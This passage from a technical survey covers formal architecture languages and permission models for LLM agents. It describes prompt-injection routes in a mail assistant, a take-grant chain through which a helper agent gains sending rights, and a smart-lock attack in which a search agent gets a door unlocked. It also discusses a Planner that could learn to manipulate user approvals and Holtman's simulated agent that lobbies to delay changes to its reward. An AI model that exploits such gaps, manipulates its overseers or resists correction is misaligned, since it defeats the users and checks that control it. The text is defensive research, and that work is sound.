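The complete design has five more components and eight more connectors. The role names "writer" and "reader" have no built-in meaning in Acme, so the constraints have to specify which way information flows.

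Those constraints come from Armani, an extension of Acme described in *Capturing Software Architecture Design Expertise with Armani* (Monroe, 1998). A designer writes them in first-order logic, with phrases such as "for all connectors". Variables may range only over finite sets, so a checker can try every case and will always finish. An invariant is a constraint the design must satisfy, while a heuristic is a rule of thumb that the type checker ignores.

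A constraint inside a component's type may mention only that component's own parts. The Reader's type can therefore state that the Reader has exactly one output port, but the rule that only the Monitor may connect to the Sender has to be written at the system level. Someone has to be responsible for the system-level rules, because without them nothing forbids the wrong connection, however carefully the team reviews each component.

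Monroe designed Armani to describe a system's structure and the ways that structure may change, but not its run-time behaviour. A successful check establishes that the file contains the right connectors, but does not verify that the running program has the same ones.

### The mail assistant's policy as rules

The policy needs one list and three rules. The notation below is informal, but several of the languages in this section could express it.

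```
permitted:
  User    -> Planner, Monitor
  Planner -> Monitor
  Inbox   -> Reader
  Reader  -> Monitor
  Store   -> Monitor
  Monitor -> Reader, Sender, User

rule DIRECT:
  for every connection c:
    source(c) -> target(c) is permitted

rule PLANNER:
  Planner is not in reach(Inbox, avoiding User)

rule SENDER:
  for every component x except Monitor and Sender:
    Sender is not in reach(x, avoiding Monitor)
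```

Here reach(x, avoiding y) is the set of components that information from x can get to without passing through y. To compute it, the tool starts with a set containing only x, repeatedly adds any component other than y that has a connection leading to it from a member of the set, and stops when there is nothing left to add.

DIRECT is the direct-flow check. The tool looks up each of the design's nine connections in the list. It finds all nine, so the rule holds.

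PLANNER is a reachability check. The set starts as {Inbox}. The Inbox connects to the Reader, which joins, and the Reader connects to the Monitor, which joins too. From the Monitor there are connections to the Reader, which is already in the set, to the Sender, which joins, and to the User, whom the rule excludes. The Sender has no outgoing connections. The result is

{Inbox, Reader, Monitor, Sender},

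which doesn't contain the Planner, so the rule holds. If it did not exclude the User, it would fail, because the User can pass a stranger's text on to the Planner.

Now suppose that users complain that the assistant can't act on what their emails ask for, and an engineer adds a connector called new_mail from the Inbox to the Planner. The tool's report would look something like this:

```
FAIL  DIRECT    new_mail: Inbox -> Planner is not permitted
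FAIL  PLANNER   path avoiding User: Inbox -> Planner
PASS  SENDER
```

SENDER still holds because everything sent must pass through the Monitor, but a stranger's email can now influence which steps the Monitor is asked to carry out.

The overlap between DIRECT and PLANNER is useful because an engineer in a hurry may respond to a DIRECT failure by adding Inbox -> Planner to the permitted list. DIRECT then holds, but PLANNER still fails. Ideally, the people who build the connections also can't edit the policy.

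The reachability rule can also sensibly allow a flow that the list forbids. When the designer split the Monitor into a Gate, which checks recipients, and a Filler, which handles text, the old policy forbade the Gate from reporting a refused plan to the Planner. If whoever approves the policy now permits that arrow, PLANNER holds, because information from the Inbox can reach only the Reader, the Filler and the Sender without passing through the User. If the Monitor were still a single component, the same report would break the rule through the path Inbox → Reader → Monitor → Planner.

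### Resolute's claims about an aircraft

Engineers have applied much the same reachability check to a drone. They described the drone in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), an industry standard for embedded systems that covers both software and the hardware it runs on. *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) presents a language for stating claims about an AADL model and rules for justifying them. The tool searches for a proof of each claim and lays it out as an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure. The drone's flight software had 35 threads and more than 50,000 lines of C, and the AADL model was over 7,000 lines long.

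One claim was that the motor controller receives only messages that have passed through a component called Decrypt. The rule for this claim traces messages back from the controller, and requires each incoming connection either to carry sensor data or to deliver messages unaltered from a permitted source. That source must be Decrypt itself or a component that receives only messages that have passed through Decrypt. The same rules were applied to two versions of the model. In one, a safety controller could send messages that bypassed Decrypt, and the tool marked the claim as failed and showed the connection responsible.

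Working backwards like this never ends if the connections form a loop, as some did in the model of the real aircraft. Gacek and colleagues therefore computed the set of components that messages could reach without passing through Decrypt, and showed that the motor controller was not in that set. The mail assistant needs the same method because the Monitor sends questions to the Reader, which sends answers back.

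When a claim fails in Resolute, the tool has found no proof of it, but the claim may still be true. The rules may not cover every way to justify a claim, so a designer cannot use the negation of a claim as evidence for something else. A designer can negate computations over the model, however, because these always have a definite answer. The mail assistant's three rules are all computations of this kind, so a failure always points to a real connection in the model.

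Resolute does not check that the model matches the real system. In one of its own examples, a rule declares a process's memory protected if the model lists its operating system as "seL4", a small system with a mathematically verified core. The tool only looks up that text, so the claim succeeds even if the aircraft runs something else. Gacek and colleagues acknowledge that users may write any rules they like and that experts still have to review the resulting argument.

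*ACCESS* (2024), a later method for building assurance cases, adds that Resolute works only on the architecture, because applying it to the implementation would produce too many states to examine. Engineers can narrow the gap between the two by using the model to generate the code that connects the components. The drone project was developing tools to generate this code and the system's configuration data. If the mail assistant's connections were generated from its checked file, an engineer could not add new_mail without changing that file.

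### Wright's protocols and AGREE's contracts

An arrow doesn't show the order of events along it. In Wright, which Robert Allen and David Garlan developed at Carnegie Mellon in the 1990s, the designer specifies this order by describing each port and role as a process in CSP (communicating sequential processes). CSP is an algebra in which a → P means "event a happens, then the component behaves as P".

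Take the approvals that the mail assistant's Monitor requests from the User. The connector has two roles:

Approver = ask → (yes → Approver ⊓ no → Approver)

Asker = ask → (yes → Asker □ no → Asker)

The symbol ⊓ means that the component itself chooses, and □ means that the other side chooses. This ⊓ is unrelated to the one used for labels. The User chooses yes or no, and whoever asked must be ready for either answer.

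Suppose a programmer gives the Monitor a port that repeats ask → yes and doesn't handle the User answering no. When the User does answer no, neither side can continue. A tool can find this mistake without running the system by checking that the port, within the sequences of events its role allows, never refuses an event the role has to accept. Allen and Garlan proved that if every port passes this test, the connector is free of deadlock, and the connector's central process stays within what the roles allow, then filling the roles with the real ports cannot introduce a deadlock.

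Writing out a protocol also reveals any flow it needs that the policy does not allow. The approval protocol needs a flow in each direction, and the policy allows both. If the Planner had to wait for an "accepted" event before sending its next plan, that event would be a flow from the Monitor to the Planner, which the policy forbids. Wright does not check for secrecy, so a component may follow its protocol exactly while leaking data in the content of its messages. Wright also does not check whether the code obeys the protocol. If the component is a language model, the surrounding program can enforce the protocol by accepting only the outputs that are legal at each point.

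Rules about the content of messages require contracts. AGREE, the Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment, is an extension of AADL from the same group of engineers that developed Resolute. The designer gives each component an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs, and gives the system as a whole an assumption and a guarantee too. The tool then tries to prove two things:

1. each component's assumption follows from the system's assumption and the guarantees of the other components;
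2. the system's guarantee follows from the system's assumption and all the components' guarantees.

For the mail assistant, the Monitor can guarantee that every message it hands over is addressed to someone on the User's list. The Sender can guarantee that it sends only what the Monitor hands over, to the address given. Together, these guarantees imply that all mail goes to someone on the list. The proof doesn't rely on the Reader, so the result holds whatever the Reader writes.

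AGREE assumes that each component meets its guarantees, so someone has to establish separately that the code does. That is feasible for the Monitor and the Sender, which are small ordinary programs. Nobody knows how to prove a guarantee about a language model's behavior such as "the Reader's summaries never contain instructions from a stranger". AGREE would still accept that guarantee and derive consequences from it, but they would be unsupported. A sensible rule for agents is to give trained components only guarantees that the surrounding code enforces, such as a maximum length.

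### Secrecy types in MILS-AADL

Contracts of this kind describe what may happen in a single run, but under van der Meyden's definitions a forbidden flow is a difference between runs. A type system can check for such flows by tracking which values depend on which others. In *Security Type Checking for MILS-AADL Specifications*, van der Pol and Noll propose one for MILS-AADL, a variant of AADL made for MILS designs. A MILS-AADL component has modes, which are the states of a small automaton, and transitions between them. The designer marks every port, variable and mode as secret (H) or public (L).

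Their example resembles Rushby's encryption device, with its bypass for headers. Four rules do most of the work:

- No connection may lead from a secret port to a public one.
- If an expression combines several values, it is secret if any of them is.
- Encrypting a secret value gives a public result.
- A transition that depends on a secret may not change anything public.

The last rule is needed because properly encrypted outputs can still reveal a secret. Suppose a component encrypts a number, publishes the result, and then reads a secret bit. If the bit is 1, it encrypts the same number again with new randomness and publishes the new result. If the bit is 0, it publishes a copy of the earlier result. An outsider can learn the bit by checking whether the two published texts are identical. The rule rejects this component because its choice of transition depends on a secret and changes a public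 output.

Much must still be taken on trust. Van der Pol and Noll present work in progress. They conjecture that well-typed designs don't leak but only sketch a proof, and they had not yet built the tool. The user must also confirm some properties that the type rules don't check, for example that secret choices don't decide which public mode comes next and that a component can't remain in secret steps forever. The printed connection rule also contains a slip that a machine-checked proof would probably have exposed. The paper writes the order as H ⊑ L, and with that order its definition of subtypes lets a secret port feed a public one, the opposite of the rule's stated purpose.

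The approach still works for trained components, even though nobody can write a language model as a handful of modes and transitions. The designer can treat the whole network as one unknown operation on its inputs and mark its output as secret if any input was secret. This is safe, but almost everything soon ends up marked as secret.

The mail assistant would fail this type check because its outgoing mail may contain private records in readable form, and encryption is the only operation in this simplified language that makes secret data public. The designer would have to add a rule that allows deliberate release, and the guarantee would then depend on that rule.

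### DESIRE and a language for secure BDI agents

Researchers were writing formal architectures for AI agents long before language models. In the 1990s, Frances Brazier, Catholijn Jonker and Jan Treur, in Amsterdam, worked on DESIRE, a framework for specifying systems of reasoning components. Unusually, DESIRE declares information and control separately. An information link connects one component's output to another's input and defines how to translate the facts that pass between them. Task control rules determine when a component or link becomes active, depending for instance on whether another component has reached its goal.

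In DESIRE, the mail assistant would have a link that carries the plan from the Planner to the Monitor, and a task-control rule that activates the link and the Monitor once the Planner has succeeded. DESIRE's formal semantics defines a component's state as an assignment of true, false or unknown to each fact, and the component's behaviour as a sequence of such states. One can therefore prove properties of the whole system from properties of its parts. The parts were usually sets of logical rules that a person could read and reason about. A language model used as a component would have declared inputs and outputs but no readable rules.

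Links and control are specified separately, so a checker that looks only at the links will miss flows created by control. Suppose a task-control rule reactivates the Planner whenever the Reader fails to produce a summary. A stranger can then make the Planner run again by sending an unreadable email, even though no link connects the Reader and the Planner. Control always implies a flow, so the designer has to translate the task-control rules into arrows as well.

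Mouratidis and colleagues propose SKwyRL-ADL, a language that describes agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI), a model from philosophy and cognitive science. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has committed to carry out. Each agent is a component that computes by carrying out plans and holds its data as beliefs. Its ports are either sensors, which require a service, or effectors, which provide one. A configuration binds sensors to effectors.

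Mouratidis and colleagues argue that earlier languages for multi-agent systems largely neglected security, and their own includes a security model alongside the agent and architectural models. They define its concepts in Z, a specification notation based on set theory. A tool can check that a Z specification is well formed, and a person can prove theorems from it, usually with considerable effort. Such a proof would cover agents that actually choose from a written set of plans, but it may not hold for a language model given the same plans as text, because the model might not follow them.

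### Files that record permissions

Most formats for current agents are simpler. Several groups have independently named theirs Agent Definition Language, or ADL, which is also the usual abbreviation for architecture description languages.

The Eclipse Foundation's version, as heise's *Eclipse ADL* describes it, is structured text for business departments. An author writes a use case such as "password reset", with the steps to take, a recommended solution and a fallback, and a compiler turns it into prompts. The language is part of an Eclipse agent platform that Deutsche Telekom already uses for a customer-service chatbot. The text is easy to review and keep under version control. But a compiled step such as "ask for the registered email address" is an instruction in the model's context alongside everything else it reads, and nothing in the format itself prevents the model from skipping it.

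A second ADL, *Agent Definition Language (ADL)* (Nederveld, 2026), is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Version 02, apparently the latest, dates from March 2026 and expired on 19 September without becoming a standard. It defines a file that describes an agent's identity, tools, permissions and data. Permissions cover network hosts, file paths, environment variables, commands and resource limits. Whatever the file doesn't grant is denied, and a pattern that denies something overrides one that allows it. The software that runs the agent must enforce these rules. If it can't enforce a category of permissions, it must warn the user before the agent starts.

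A tool can check that the file has the right form. It can also check one secrecy rule, which requires the agent's overall sensitivity level to be at least as high as that of each of its tools and data sources. The levels, from lowest to highest, are public, internal, confidential and restricted.

This is much less than a flow policy. Suppose the mail assistant's file lists one tool that reads the Store, marked confidential, and another that sends mail. If the agent as a whole is marked confidential, the file satisfies the rule, even though it doesn't specify whether the first tool's results may go into the second tool's messages. The format also describes the agent as a unit, so it can't distinguish the Planner's permissions from the Reader's. Deny-by-default permissions would limit the damage from many attacks, but the attack in which a stranger's email gets a private message forwarded uses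 only permissions the assistant needs for its normal work.

All Things Open's *Agent Definition Language* promotes what seems to be a third format of that name and compares it to OpenAPI, the common standard for describing web services. A newer Internet-Draft, *Autonomous Agent Interchange Format (AAIF)* (Van Bussel, 2026), comes closer to describing an architecture. It includes the arrangement of several agents, for example as a pipeline in which they run one after another. That arrangement would give a checker a graph to work on, but it doesn't specify which flows are forbidden.

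*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) presents a language for specifying what text enters a model's context and how the context changes from one call to the next, which these files leave vague. The language is meant to let researchers reproduce and compare systems, but a designer could also use it to document that the Planner's context contains the user's request and the standing instructions, and nothing from the Inbox. It assumes that an agent works in discrete steps and that its state doesn't change while the program is assembling a context. It can't yet cleanly describe agents that run asynchronously and share data that any of them can change, and unexpected flows are especially likely in such systems.

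### Formats with a semantics

Proving a claim about a design requires a mathematical definition of what the design file means, such as the set of behaviours it allows. Without one, two programs can interpret the same file differently and both be correct. *λ_A* (2026) reports that no popular framework for building agents has such a definition, and provides one by translating configuration files into a typed lambda calculus, a small formal programming language. Its theorems are fully proved in 1,519 lines of Coq, a program that checks every step.

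Its rules can detect, for example, an agent that has no tool for ending its loop and may therefore run forever. Among 835 configurations from GitHub, 94.1% were structurally incomplete under the definition. An agent with an incomplete configuration may still work, because other code in the program may supply what is missing. The theorems proved in Coq concern only the calculus. The evidence that the translation preserves a file's meaning is empirical, because the files had no formal meaning to compare the translation with.

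*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) goes further and derives the architecture itself from an ontology, a formal description of the agent's field of work. A human expert writes the ontology, which lists the kinds of things in the field, the processes they undergo and the rules that apply. Sterling calls the data that a process reads or writes its footprint. Processes with similar footprints form a role, and the agent in that role sees only the data in their combined footprint. A language model carries out this derivation.

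Agents in this design, called Agentic Redux, cannot change the shared data themselves. They can only send proposed changes to a central component, the meta-agent, which tests the result of each change against a list of invariants and commits it only if all of them hold. Every decision goes into a log that nobody can edit. Sterling's introductory example is a $100,000 budget from which one agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000. Each payment is within the budget, but agents acting independently could make both and overspend. In Agentic Redux, both proposals go through the meta-agent, which rejects the second.

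The same problem arises in medical billing, for which Sterling created the design. Under the Arizona rules he describes, a patient who has gone 90 days without a positive drug test is entitled to three detailed tests in 90 days, but after a positive result, the patient is entitled to only one in seven days. A billing agent that hasn't yet received yesterday's positive result will approve a test that the insurer won't pay for.

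The main theorem is that invariants that hold at the start also hold in every state the system can reach, whatever the agents propose, even under prompt injection. A second result is that each agent sees and affects only its own part of the data. Both results concern the formal model. Sterling warns that real software has bugs and recommends a separate layer of run-time checks. The invariants may also fail if a supervising person overrides the meta-agent. Sterling discloses that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs. He caught errors in earlier versions and now considers the proofs sound, but a check by a program like Coq would be much more convincing, because the value of the result lies in its certainty.

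Even if its proofs are perfect, the main theorem doesn't rule out forbidden information flows, because an invariant is a property of a single state and detecting a flow requires comparing two runs. Suppose the first agent can't see what the second has spent. It proposes its own payment of $45,000, the payment is refused, and its slice of the data doesn't change. If only the budget invariant could have stopped the payment, the first agent now knows that the second has spent its $60,000. The refusal revealed this even though the meta-agent kept every invariant and showed each agent only its own slice. A flow policy for this system would need an arrow from each agent to the other through the meta-agent, or a meta-agent whose refusals depend only on what the proposing agent is already allowed to know.

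## Specifying which module may control which

In Sterling's billing system, the agents can only propose changes, and the meta-agent commits or rejects them. A specification that gave each of them "control" over the budget would lose this difference. The word covers at least eight powers:

- invoke: make another component run;
- approve: give a consent without which an operation can't go ahead;
- refuse: block an operation that another component has requested;
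- stop: halt a component that is already running;
- override: reverse a decision that another component has made;
- modify: change another component's code, rules or settings;
- create: start a new component;
- delegate: pass a permission on to another component.

Some of these powers are more dangerous than others. A component that wrongly refuses requests delays the work, but one that can modify the Monitor can give itself the other seven powers.

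### The mail assistant's control relations

| Holder | Over | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| User | Planner | invoke, stop |
| User | Monitor | approve or refuse a message, stop, modify the list of permitted recipients |
| Planner | Monitor | invoke, by submitting a plan |
| Monitor | Reader | invoke, stop |
| Monitor | Sender | invoke, refuse calls to it, stop |

In the other 37 ordered pairs, the first module may not control the second. All five pairs in the table are also among the nine permitted flows, because control requires a flow in the same direction. The Monitor can refuse a step the Planner asked for, but it can't stop the Planner, because the policy has no arrow from the Monitor to the Planner.

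Nobody can override the Monitor, so a User who wants to write to someone new has to change the list of recipients. Nobody can create components or delegate permissions, so the table stays the same while the assistant runs.

A power can also arise by accident. If the Monitor waits indefinitely for the Reader's answer, a Reader that never answers can halt the assistant. The Monitor therefore needs a time limit on each question.

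The most important rule protects the Monitor itself:

```
learned: Planner, Reader

rule MONITOR:
  for every component x in learned:
    x may not modify, override or stop Monitor
    x may not modify anything Monitor loads its rules from
```

The last line matters if, for example, the rules are in a file and someone later gives the assistant a tool that writes files. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) imposes much the same rule in its policy language for agents. The agent may request tool calls, but may not change the policy or issue approvals. The paper acknowledges that its Python program would not enforce this boundary against arbitrary Python code running in the same process.

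### Powers on paper and powers in practice

A table of powers can describe every mechanism correctly and still be wrong about what a component can bring about. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between described powers and achievable outcomes in three coding agents, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. It listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, and worked out the smallest groups of participants that could bring each one about. A participant could be the user, an agent or a model that reviews requests.

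Suppose a clerk can request a payment and a reviewer must approve it. The smallest group that can make a payment is then the clerk and the reviewer together. If the clerk also has direct access to the payment system, the clerk can make a payment alone, even if the reviewer refuses.

OpenCode has a planning mode in which the main agent can't use the ordinary file editor, but it can still run shell commands and delegate work to other agents that edit files. Chen and colleagues found that the planning mode and the normal building mode could reach the same 537 outcomes, and that a single participant was enough for each. In Codex, switching from approval-based modes to "Full Access" added only two outcomes to the 597 already reachable. Its main effect was to remove the need for a second participant in 279 outcomes. A rule should therefore name the protected result, such as a changed file, and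 a checker should examine every route to it.

The same measurements show what happens when agents create agents. Each participant scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, and so on, averaged over all 599 outcomes. In the Codex mode that asks the user for approval, the main agent can reach 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so it scores

(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764.

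An agent that it spawns also scores 0.764. The two agents then have the same authority, and neither needs the other's consent to act. Adding agents creates a check only if the system requires them to act together.

### The access matrix and an undecidable question

The usual way to write down permissions that change is the access matrix, which Butler Lampson proposed in 1971. It has a row for every subject (anything that can act) and a column for every object (anything that can be acted on, including the subjects). Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. The mail assistant's table of control relations contains the non-empty cells of such a matrix.

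Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman added rules for changing the matrix in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). In their model, a command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A command for delegation might be:

```
command delegate_send(parent, child, tool):
  if parent owns child
  and parent has "send" over tool
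  then add "send" to the cell (child, tool)
```

The safety question is whether some sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can put a particular right into a cell that did not have it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can answer this for every set of commands.

Their proof makes the matrix imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A subject represents each square of the tape. Rights in the matrix record the symbol on each square, which square comes next, and the machine's position and state. Each instruction of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. One right appears only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could always predict whether this right appears would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

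This result concerns arbitrary commands, so some particular systems can still be analyzed. If no command creates anything, there are only finitely many possible matrices, and a program can in principle examine them all. The mail assistant is easier still because its matrix barely changes. But once the Planner can start new agents and give them permissions, the agents' own actions change the graph that the rules PLANNER and SENDER search, so checking the current graph gives little assurance about later ones.

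### The take-grant model and a chain of four steps

One way out is to allow only a small, fixed set of commands. Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder did this in the take-grant model, in which permissions form a graph and an arrow from x to y lists x's rights over y. There are four rules:

- take: if x has the right *take* over y, x may copy any right that y holds;
- grant: if x has the right *grant* over y, x may give y a copy of any right that x holds;
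- create: x may create a new component and have any rights over it;
- remove: x may give up rights.

Suppose someone extends the mail assistant with two agents. A Supervisor has permission to send mail, and a Helper browses the web. The Supervisor has *take* over the Helper, so that it can use whatever the Helper has opened. The Helper has no rights over the Supervisor or the Sender. It can still gain permission to send:

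1. The Helper creates a file, with *take* and *grant* over it.
2. The Supervisor uses its *take* right over the Helper to copy the *grant* right over the file.
3. The Supervisor uses *grant* to put its permission to send into the file, for instance by writing its access token there.
4. The Helper uses *take* to copy the permission from the file.

Nobody granted the Helper this permission directly, and the only arrow between the two agents ran from the Supervisor to the Helper.

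Lipton and Snyder showed in 1977 that if every component in a take-grant model can act, x can gain a right over y exactly when some component already has that right and a chain of *take* and *grant* arrows, pointing in either direction, connects that component to x. Passive objects such as files complicate the condition, but an algorithm can still decide it in time proportional to the size of the graph.

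The model assumes that every module cooperates. In the example, the Supervisor has to put its own permission into the file, which a well-behaved program would have no reason to do. This assumption is often too pessimistic for ordinary trusted code, but it suits a language model quite well, since a prompt injection may be enough to make it cooperate.

Recent designs for delegation among agents restrict the commands further. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a delegated permission can narrow what the parent had but never add to it, and a monitor outside the language model checks every operation that moves data. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) includes the same narrowing rule among five security goals. This rule wouldn't stop the chain above, because the Supervisor had permission to send and the Helper gained no more than that. Another of the five goals, that a stolen credential must be useless to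 any program other than the one it was issued to, would stop the chain at the last step. This goal depends on infrastructure that reliably identifies the program making a request.

### Privilege escalation without any change of permissions

A Helper that can't obtain a permission can still ask an agent that has it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an assistant that controls a smart lock. The user installs a third-party search agent with hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before every search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but it broadcasts its request to all the agents, and the trusted lock agent unlocks the door. A search agent without hidden instructions can make the same request after reading a malicious web page.

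The access matrix never changed, so a check of who holds which rights would have found nothing wrong. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation more broadly, as any action outside the minimal set needed for the user's request. Nobody knows this set in advance, so their system, SEAgent, uses rules about paths instead. SEAgent is a mandatory access control framework, meaning a central policy applies to every agent regardless of what the agent decides.

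SEAgent records each request as a graph of users, agents, tools and databases, with an arrow for every call, result and message. Tools carry five labels: what they act on, whether they read, write or execute, how sensitive the operation is, and how private and how trustworthy the result is. A policy has a goal, a path and a rule. This one covers the front door:

```
Goal deny
Path agent:$A -> * -> tool:$B
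Rule A.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND (B.sensitivity!="LOW")
```

SEAgent blocks a call to any tool of more than low sensitivity if an unverified agent requested the call through an intermediary. For each tool call, SEAgent tries the most specific policies first, applies the first match, and allows the call if none matches.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, 39.14% of the attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against SEAgent. On an extended version of a second benchmark, InjecAgent, up to 80% of the attacks in some categories succeeded against the unprotected agent, and again none against SEAgent. In a separate test on harmless tasks, SEAgent raised false alarms only in tasks with three or more tools, at a rate of 5.13%. With its memory component switched on, SEAgent made the correct tool calls 68.29% of the time, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected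 agent.

There is much less evidence on control between agents. The zero rates come from attacks on single agents. Ji and colleagues offer a case study of requests passed between agents. They also ran a multi-agent benchmark, but without labels or policies, so it measured only task success and running costs.

The published matching algorithm compares a pattern only with paths of the same length, so the star stands for exactly one component. The path from the search agent through the lock agent to the lock has three components and matches. If the search agent asked a trusted calendar agent to ask the lock agent, the path would have four components and would not match. The program may let the star stand for more than one component, but a rule meant to cover indirect requests should use a reachability check, which works for chains of any length.

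Allowing calls by default makes such gaps worse. One of the printed policies tests an attribute called "integrality", but the language's grammar only has "integrity". The tested program presumably used "integrality" throughout, but a misspelled rule that never matches would let through the calls it was meant to block, without a warning.

SEAgent's policies are also too strict for the mail assistant. One denies any sensitive write or execute operation that follows a read of unfiltered external data. By the paper's criteria, incoming mail is unfiltered external data and sending mail is a moderately sensitive operation, so the policy would block "Summarise the top three emails and send the summary to my manager". The policy tracks whether data passed from one tool to the other, but not whether that data determined the recipient or only the text.

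A policy can also leave the decision to the user, who can choose to allow the pattern permanently. This choice adds a new rule that takes priority over the others. In the mail assistant example, a user asked to approve one message can therefore modify the Monitor, and a tired user may not notice that this option does more than approve the message.

### Agenra and permissions that run out

Agenra denies whatever its policy does not allow. It also addresses a matter that access matrices usually leave out, which is how many times a component may use a permission. The task of sending one summary to the user's manager would look roughly like this:

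```
contract send_summary {
  resolve manager: Lookup() -> address
  user: [ directory.lookup("manager"),
          message.send(@manager) { args: [recipient, body], quota: 1 } ]
  application: same
}
```

The second line requires the manager's address to come from a designated directory lookup, so a stranger's email can't supply it. The user's and the application's permission lists must both allow a call, and here the two lists are identical. The quota allows one attempt, even if it fails. Separate rules specify where data may go and which operation must have produced a particular argument.

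Policies are surprisingly hard to revise when each permission can be used only a limited number of times. Suppose an agent's first permission lets it delete file B once, and its second lets it delete file A once. For each deletion, the monitor uses up the first permission that allows it. The agent can delete A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, and the agent can no longer delete B afterward. The change blocks a legitimate task and also lets the agent delete A twice.

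A better rule for choosing permissions wouldn't solve this. If one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C, the monitor has to use up one of them on A before B or C occurs. Whichever it picks, one of the two tasks, A then B or A then C, will fail.

Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check each revision before anyone uses it. Their tool looks for a proof that whenever the old policy had enough quota for a call, the new one does too, and that the remaining quotas still match well enough for the same to hold at the next call. In a set of 51 revisions, it certified all 21 that kept every existing workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. They wrote these revisions themselves, so the result does not show how well the tool would work on typical changes. The tool also certified a real revision, in which the developers of an app builder called Dyad raised a message quota from five to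 ten.

A certificate of this kind doesn't show that the new policy is safe. For example, raising the mail quota from one to two keeps every old workflow but also allows a second email, which the task may forbid. A second tool searches the possible sequences of calls for such problems. For a small application with six tools, searching sequences of up to eight events visited about 12 million states and took 154 seconds, so this method is only practical for small workflows.

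Agenra's core, which checks each call, is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs about programs. The proofs don't cover the Python code that translates policies and runs the tools, or mistakes in the policy itself. Shivakumar and colleagues found such a mistake in their first policy for sending a report, which required the text to be public but not to come from the report. When they replayed calls recorded during attacks, this policy let through five that sent other public text. A simple guard they had written by hand rejected all five, and so did Agenra once they added the missing rule.

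In live trials, fixed attacks got an unguarded agent based on the Qwen model to send the confidential report in 15 of 20 runs, and one based on Hermes in 1 of 20. Agenra and the handwritten guard each prevented this in every run. The attacks still disrupted the agents' work, and with or without a guard, the Qwen agent completed only 5 of its 20 tasks and the Hermes agent only 10. In GitHub tasks with newer Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so these trials couldn't show a benefit from adding one. Because the handwritten guard blocked the attacks as well as Agenra did, the case for Agenra rests on being able to check changes to a policy.

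### What a trained component gains by influencing

All these rules limit what a component can do. Even if a trained component uses only permitted flows, it may learn to influence something because doing so raises its reward. Suppose developers train the Planner to maximise the share of its plans that the User approves. It could learn to write better plans, or to word them so that the User stops reading carefully. Both use the permitted route from the Planner through the Monitor to the User.

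*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) analyses this second sense of control with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs without loops that have three kinds of nodes: decisions the agent makes, utilities it is trained to maximise, and other variables. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second or, if the second is a decision, that the agent knows the first when it decides.

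Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The post affects whether the user clicks, and it also affects the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks:

post → clicks, and post → opinion → clicks.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, its influence on that variable changes its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that a single-decision diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility. The user's opinion lies on such a path. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the same kind of path exists.

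To illustrate the definition, suppose a political post gets a click with probability 0.8 and a neutral post with probability 0.6. The political post does well partly because it makes the user angrier. If the user's opinion stayed as the neutral post would have left it, the political post would get a click with probability only 0.5. The optimal system shows the political post, and the post's influence on the user's opinion changes the system's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.8. The system therefore has an incentive to control that opinion.

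Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinion then brings no reward, because there is no longer a path from opinion to utility. The model must not learn from clicks that earlier posts influenced, because its predictions have to be based on the original preferences.

Designers can use the criterion to rule out incentives, because there is no incentive without a path. It needs only the arrows, so a tool can apply it with the same kind of search as the rules for information flow. If there is a path, whether there is an incentive depends on the numbers, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it is.

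This holds only if the diagram is correct and the agent behaves optimally. A missing arrow can hide an incentive, and Everitt and colleagues note that these diagrams are poorly suited to representing causal relationships that change over time. A trained network is not an optimal agent, so it may miss a kind of manipulation that would increase its reward, or learn a manipulative habit that brings it no reward.

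Two agents can also have the same diagram and behave very differently. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, describes a simulated car factory run by an agent that earns more for petrol cars than for electric ones. People later change its reward function to favour electric cars. The agent can delay the change by spending some of its resources on lobbying. An ordinary agent does so, and if its lobbying is effective enough, the change never happens.

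Holtman's safer agent has an extra term in its reward. When the people replace the old reward function p with a new one i, the agent receives

V(p) − V(i),

where V is the reward it could expect in future under each function. This compensates it exactly for the change, so it has nothing to gain from a delay, and in this simulation it never lobbies. The compensation doesn't always work. In a second simulation, the people would disable the petrol machinery if the agent ignored their change. This affected the calculation of V(p), and the safer agent lobbied too when its lobbying power was in a middle range.

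Holtman found that the causal influence diagram he drew for the safer agent also "perfectly models" the ordinary one. The safer agent's extra term changes the reward formula but none of the arrows. A check based on the diagram alone must therefore give both agents the same result, even though only one of them lobbies in the first simulation. A specification that uses such diagrams should also include the reward formula.

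### Path-specific objectives

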